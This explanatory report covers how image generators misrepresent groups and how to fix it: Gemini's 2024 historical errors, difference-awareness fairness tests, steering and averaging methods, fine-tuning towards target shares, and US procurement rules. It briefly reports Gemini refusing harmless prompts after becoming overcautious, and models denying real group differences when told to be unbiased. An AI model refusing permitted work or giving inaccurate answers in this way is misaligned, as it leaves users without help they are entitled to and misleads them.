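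Rewriting may also help with merged bodies. It is less promising against stereotypes in general, because telling language models to avoid stereotypes did not clearly reduce harmful associations in the StereoTales experiment.

### What went wrong with Gemini in 2024

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google explained the errors on 23 February, three weeks after it launched the image feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature, which used the image model Imagen 2, to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

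Raghavan gives two causes for the failure. The tuning for variety did not allow for cases "that should clearly not show a range", which led to the inaccurate pictures. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. This is the same kind of failure as a word filter that blocks too much.

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people while it worked on a better version. The pause did not affect Search or the underlying models, which Raghavan describes as separate. He does not specify in the post whether "tuned" means that Google changed the model, rewrote prompts or both. The case therefore shows the danger of applying one rule to every prompt more clearly than that of any particular technique.

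Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the fault under controlled conditions in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 756 records of the actual racial or gender make-up of groups who took part in historical events. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw these groups, with and without a request for diversity. They report that the requests reduced factual accuracy by 11.03% on average.

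For race, the main score measures whether each picture correctly includes or omits each of seven racial groups. DALL·E 3 scored about 56.5% with either of two versions of a diversity request. Removing the request would not have made the pictures accurate, because the model scored only 64.9% without it. The gender results are less reliable because the paper prints one row of identical figures for both models, probably by mistake.

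Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the group's make-up on Wikipedia and add it to the prompt. This raised DALL·E 3's score to 68.6% or 69.5%, depending on the diversity request, both higher than with no request. This is good evidence that a product can add a diversity request without losing historical accuracy if it checks the facts first. The method would not help with events whose participants Wikipedia doesn't describe.

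### When treating groups alike is an error

Gemini's pictures are an example of a more general problem that Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied in language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Of the 37 fairness tests they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group differences completely. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise a difference that matters *difference awareness*.

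Whether a difference between groups matters depends on the question. *Descriptive* questions have a factual answer. American law on compulsory military service applies only to men, so a model that treats men and women alike gives a wrong answer. *Normative* questions depend on values, and anyone who disputes the expected answer has to dispute the value behind it. One is whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The expected answer is the white American, because the war bonnet has cultural significance for the Lakota but not for white Americans.

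Wang and colleagues call a third kind *correlation* tasks, such as completing the sentence "The woman worked as", where the prompt leaves open whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be. A request for "a photo of a nurse" is also of this kind, while one for "the Founding Fathers" is closer to a descriptive question. Gemini applied a policy that suits the nurse request to the Founding Fathers request.

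One of the normative tests rests on the value judgment that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. The same judgment would justify fixing pictures that merge women with hippopotamuses before fixing those that do the same to men, even if both errors were equally frequent.

Each of the eight tests has 1,000 questions where the difference between two groups matters and 1,000 where it doesn't. The model can choose either group or answer that they are the same. The first score, DiffAware, is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which it chooses the correct group:

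$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

Here *A* counts correct choices, *B* counts choices of the wrong group, and *C* counts answers that the groups are the same. The second score, CtxtAware, penalises a model for seeing differences where there are none:

$$\text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

*D* and *E* count the times the model chose one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. A model that always answers "the same" scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that answers correctly on all 1,000 questions where it should choose a group, but also chooses one on all 1,000 where it should treat them alike, scores 1 on DiffAware and only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

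Two models that scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on the tests that measure DiffAware and CtxtAware. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware scores. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women are overrepresented in an occupation would then deny any difference. More capable models scored no better on DiffAware, though they did score better on CtxtAware.

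Those models date from 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative tests. They suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Their remedy is to have the model decide whether the groups should be treated differently in the situation before it answers the question.

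This produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-test combinations, even though one competing method gave the model a solved pair of examples from the same test. DiffAware alone does not penalise a model for identifying too many differences, so the 28 wins do not by themselves show better judgement overall. Zhang and colleagues also found that in some models the shortcut moved to the first step, and that correcting the first step did not always improve the final answer.

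None of this research tested pictures, but it is relevant to image products because the software that rewrites prompts is often a language model. That software could first check whether the prompt already determines who should be in the picture, and add a random gender or ethnicity only if it doesn't. For example, it would add one to "a nurse" but not to "a nurse at a field hospital in the Crimean War".

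### Steering the model while it draws

A developer with access to the model can change its internal calculations instead of the prompt. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) does this in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences each part of the picture. It compares the layers' output for prompts with and without an attribute such as "male" to obtain a *steering vector*, a direction that corresponds to the attribute. Adding this vector during generation makes the attribute more likely to appear.

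For each picture, EquiSteer picks an attribute at random, such as "female". It removes any existing signal for "male" or "female" and then adds the chosen one:

$$c' = (I - UU^\top)\,c + \alpha\, s_a$$

Here *c* is the layer's output for one part of the picture, *U* contains the directions for all the attributes, *s*ₐ is the steering vector for the chosen attribute, and *α* is its strength. Without the removal step, the picture could show a mixture of attributes.

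The method also shouldn't steer prompts that already name an attribute, such as "a male nurse". At the first generation step, it measures how strongly the layer's output points towards each attribute. The threshold is halfway between the average for prompts that name the attribute and the average for prompts that don't. If the measurement is above the threshold, the model generates the image without steering.

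Gaintseva and colleagues tested EquiSteer on gender, race and age across four generators, and it reduced the average gap from an equal distribution by up to 87% with little effect on picture quality. EquiSteer is much better controlled than asking for diversity, but it does not solve the Gemini problem. Its threshold separates prompts that name a gender from those that don't, such as "a pope". A strong link between popes and men might push the signal above the threshold anyway, but a strong link between chief executives and men could do the same. The threshold cannot distinguish a historical fact from a stereotype, because the model has learned both as associations.

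Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, steer image generation away from biased concepts. They report that this reduces gender, ethnic and age bias in pictures of nurses, firefighters and chief executives, with almost no extra computation. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) changes the encoded prompt instead. In a test on the generator FLUX with 100 pictures per profession, this made the people shown more diverse, and the pictures still matched the profession about as well as before.

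Some developers permanently edit the model's weights instead of steering it. The edit may weaken if someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examines this risk for image generators. Steering avoids that risk, but anyone who downloads an open model can turn the steering off.

### Women who pose and men who work

All of these methods change how many women appear, but none is designed to change what the women are doing. Chakraborty and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same random noise, prompting for "a realistic photograph" of a man in a given job and then of a woman in the same job. The man typically did the job, while the woman smiled or posed for the camera. In one pair, the male veterinarian examines the dog, while the female veterinarian looks at the viewer.

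They call this *depiction bias*. To measure it without deciding in advance what to look for, they had a model describe details of each picture, such as activity, gaze, posture and objects, without mentioning gender. They turned the recurring descriptions into a fixed list of features before comparing men with women. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs with few women. The generators also drew women younger in better-paid jobs.

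This is closer to a problematic association than a skewed count is, because each picture can repeat the old narrative that men act and women are there to be looked at. It also undermines the most obvious workaround, since someone who asks for a woman engineer to break a stereotype may get a different one.

Diffusion models settle a picture's layout in the first few steps, and Chakraborty and colleagues use this to remove the difference. For the first *K* steps, the model follows the average of its predictions for the man and the woman. After that, it follows only the prompt that the user wrote:

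$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,(v_i^{\text{man}} + v_i^{\text{woman}}) & i \le K \\ v_i^{\text{requested}} & i > K \end{cases}$$

Both pictures then share a layout in which the person is working. Averaging matters because the early steps can also fix the gender. When the researchers started with one gender and then switched to the other, as few as half of the pictures showed the gender they requested.

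Averaging reduced the differences in activity, gaze, posture and similar features by 79% to 97% in four generators. It kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures and took about 1.2 times as much computation. The researchers used their own measure of these differences, which no one outside the team has tested yet. They expect the method to work with more than two groups, so a developer could try averaging "an Egyptian cooking" with several other nationalities. Averaging might not remove unwanted traditional dress, because the model may add clothing after the steps that fix the layout.

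### Fine-tuning towards a target

To correct a skew, fine-tuning has to score a whole batch of pictures, not one at a time as T-HITL does. In a simplified form, the developer generates many pictures of engineers, has software estimate the share of women, *s*, and adds a penalty for missing the target *r*:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,(s - r)^2$$

The number *λ* sets how much the target matters compared with ordinary picture quality. The target can be an equal split, the makeup of the workforce or anything else the developer can justify.

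Gaintseva and colleagues consider such tuning effective, but point out that it needs extra data and access to the model's weights, and must be repeated for each new model. Recent measurements of its effects seem to be scarce. Research in 2025 and 2026 focuses more on steering, perhaps because steering takes fewer resources to test.

The penalty also makes the model depend on the software that counts women and men. Suppose the software mistakes one woman in five for a man and never makes the opposite mistake. A developer who tuned the model until the software reported 50% women would actually get 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). Tests that used the same software would show a perfect balance, so people need to check a sample by hand.

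Tuning on a target share is also a poor way to correct rare faults. If a model adds a weapon to one in 1,000 pictures of Muslim men, a batch of 100 will usually contain no such picture, so the penalty will be zero. Reviewing pictures individually suits that fault better.

### Changing the training data

Changing the data addresses the cause directly. The best evidence that this works is an experiment in which Mohus and colleagues created a link between two features by changing only how often they appeared together. Making the opposite change should weaken a link, but a developer would have to make it across a huge collection of data.

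For the prompt "an engineer", captions that mention no gender matter most. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, about 50 of every 100 engineers had such captions, and five of those 50 were women. To raise that share to 16%, the share of women among engineers in the US workforce, a developer would need to add four pictures of women captioned "engineer", with no mention of gender, for every 100 engineers in the data. An equal split would require adding 40.

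Rewriting captions could achieve part of this without new pictures. If the developer also supplied a copy of every caption with the gender words removed, women would be 25 of the 100 engineers whose captions don't mention gender, instead of five of 50. Keeping the original captions would let the model still follow a request for a female engineer. These figures are calculated from the captions, and nobody appears to have tested the approach.

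Changing the training data could also correct faults that steering by gender or race can't. Stable Diffusion put feathers on Indigenous people in everyday situations, probably because it was trained on too few pictures of Indigenous people doing ordinary things. Adding such pictures should help, as long as they don't erase what distinguishes the group by showing everyone in the majority's clothes. Raza and colleagues say that changes to training data are costly and that outsiders can't see them in commercial systems. Companies may therefore prefer quick corrections to individual products, like Google's correction of its search summaries in August 2026.

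### The US order on "woke AI"

Developers who sell to the US government now also face pressure not to overcorrect. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which closely resembles the Gemini case. Another is a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

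Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires truthful answers to factual questions, including historical ones. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in the ideology it opposes.

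The first principle agrees with Wang and colleagues on descriptive questions, since both rule out a female pope in a picture of a real historical event. The second is harder to apply because the order gives no reference share for how often a group should appear. If a generator draws half of its engineers as women, one official could consider that manipulation and another could consider it a neutral default. Copying the proportions in the workforce also reflects a choice.

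The order covers agency purchases, not what companies sell to anyone else. It defines its subject as models that produce natural-language responses, even though its first example concerns pictures. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo issued on 11 December, partly fills that gap by requiring agencies that buy image generators to use its guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to request. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

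The rules were still changing in autumn 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

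The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides template contract language.

Hidden prompt rewriting is probably the riskiest remedy for a developer under these rules, because the order allows vendors to comply by disclosing their system prompts and similar documents. A rewriter that shows users the changed prompt and lets them undo it would be easier to defend, and would have helped Gemini's users understand what they were seeing. Separating a woman from a hippopotamus should raise no objection, since the user asked for two beings. But a cautious vendor might remove every correction, even those that stop a model from adding weapons to pictures of Muslims.

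### Matching the remedy to the fault

In the table, **E** marks an entry based on published evidence and **I** marks an inference. Most E entries rest on one or two studies.

| Category | Fault | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Animals | A woman merged with a hippopotamus | Fine-tuning on reviewed pictures (E, small test) | Other pairs keep the fault (I) |
| 2. Food or objects | A wheelchair user merged with a vegetable | Fine-tuning on reviewed pictures (E, one prompt) | The pictures become monotonous (I) |
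| 1 and 2 | The user requests the insult | A filter that reads the whole prompt (I) | It misses prompts that mix languages (E) |
| 3. Negative concepts | A weapon added to "a Muslim man" | Fine-tuning with a review question about it (I) | The model avoids drawing the group (I) |
| 3. Negative concepts | Nearly all cleaners from one ethnic group | Steering towards a target share (E for race in general, I for cleaners) | The target has no agreed justification (I) |
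| 4. Othering | Women pose while men work | Averaging the early drawing steps (E) | Up to 5% of pictures show the wrong gender (E) |
| 4. Othering | Traditional dress for every activity | More varied training pictures (I) | The group loses what distinguishes it (I) |
| 4. Misidentification | A transgender woman drawn as a man | Fine-tuning on reviewed pictures (I) | Reviewers impose one idea of how she should look (I) |
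| None: factual error | Founding Fathers of the wrong race | Looking up facts before rewriting the prompt (E) | The source is wrong or missing (I) |
| None: erasure | Scientists who are nearly all men | Adding a randomly chosen gender to the prompt (I) | Historical prompts get the wrong people (E for general diversity requests) |
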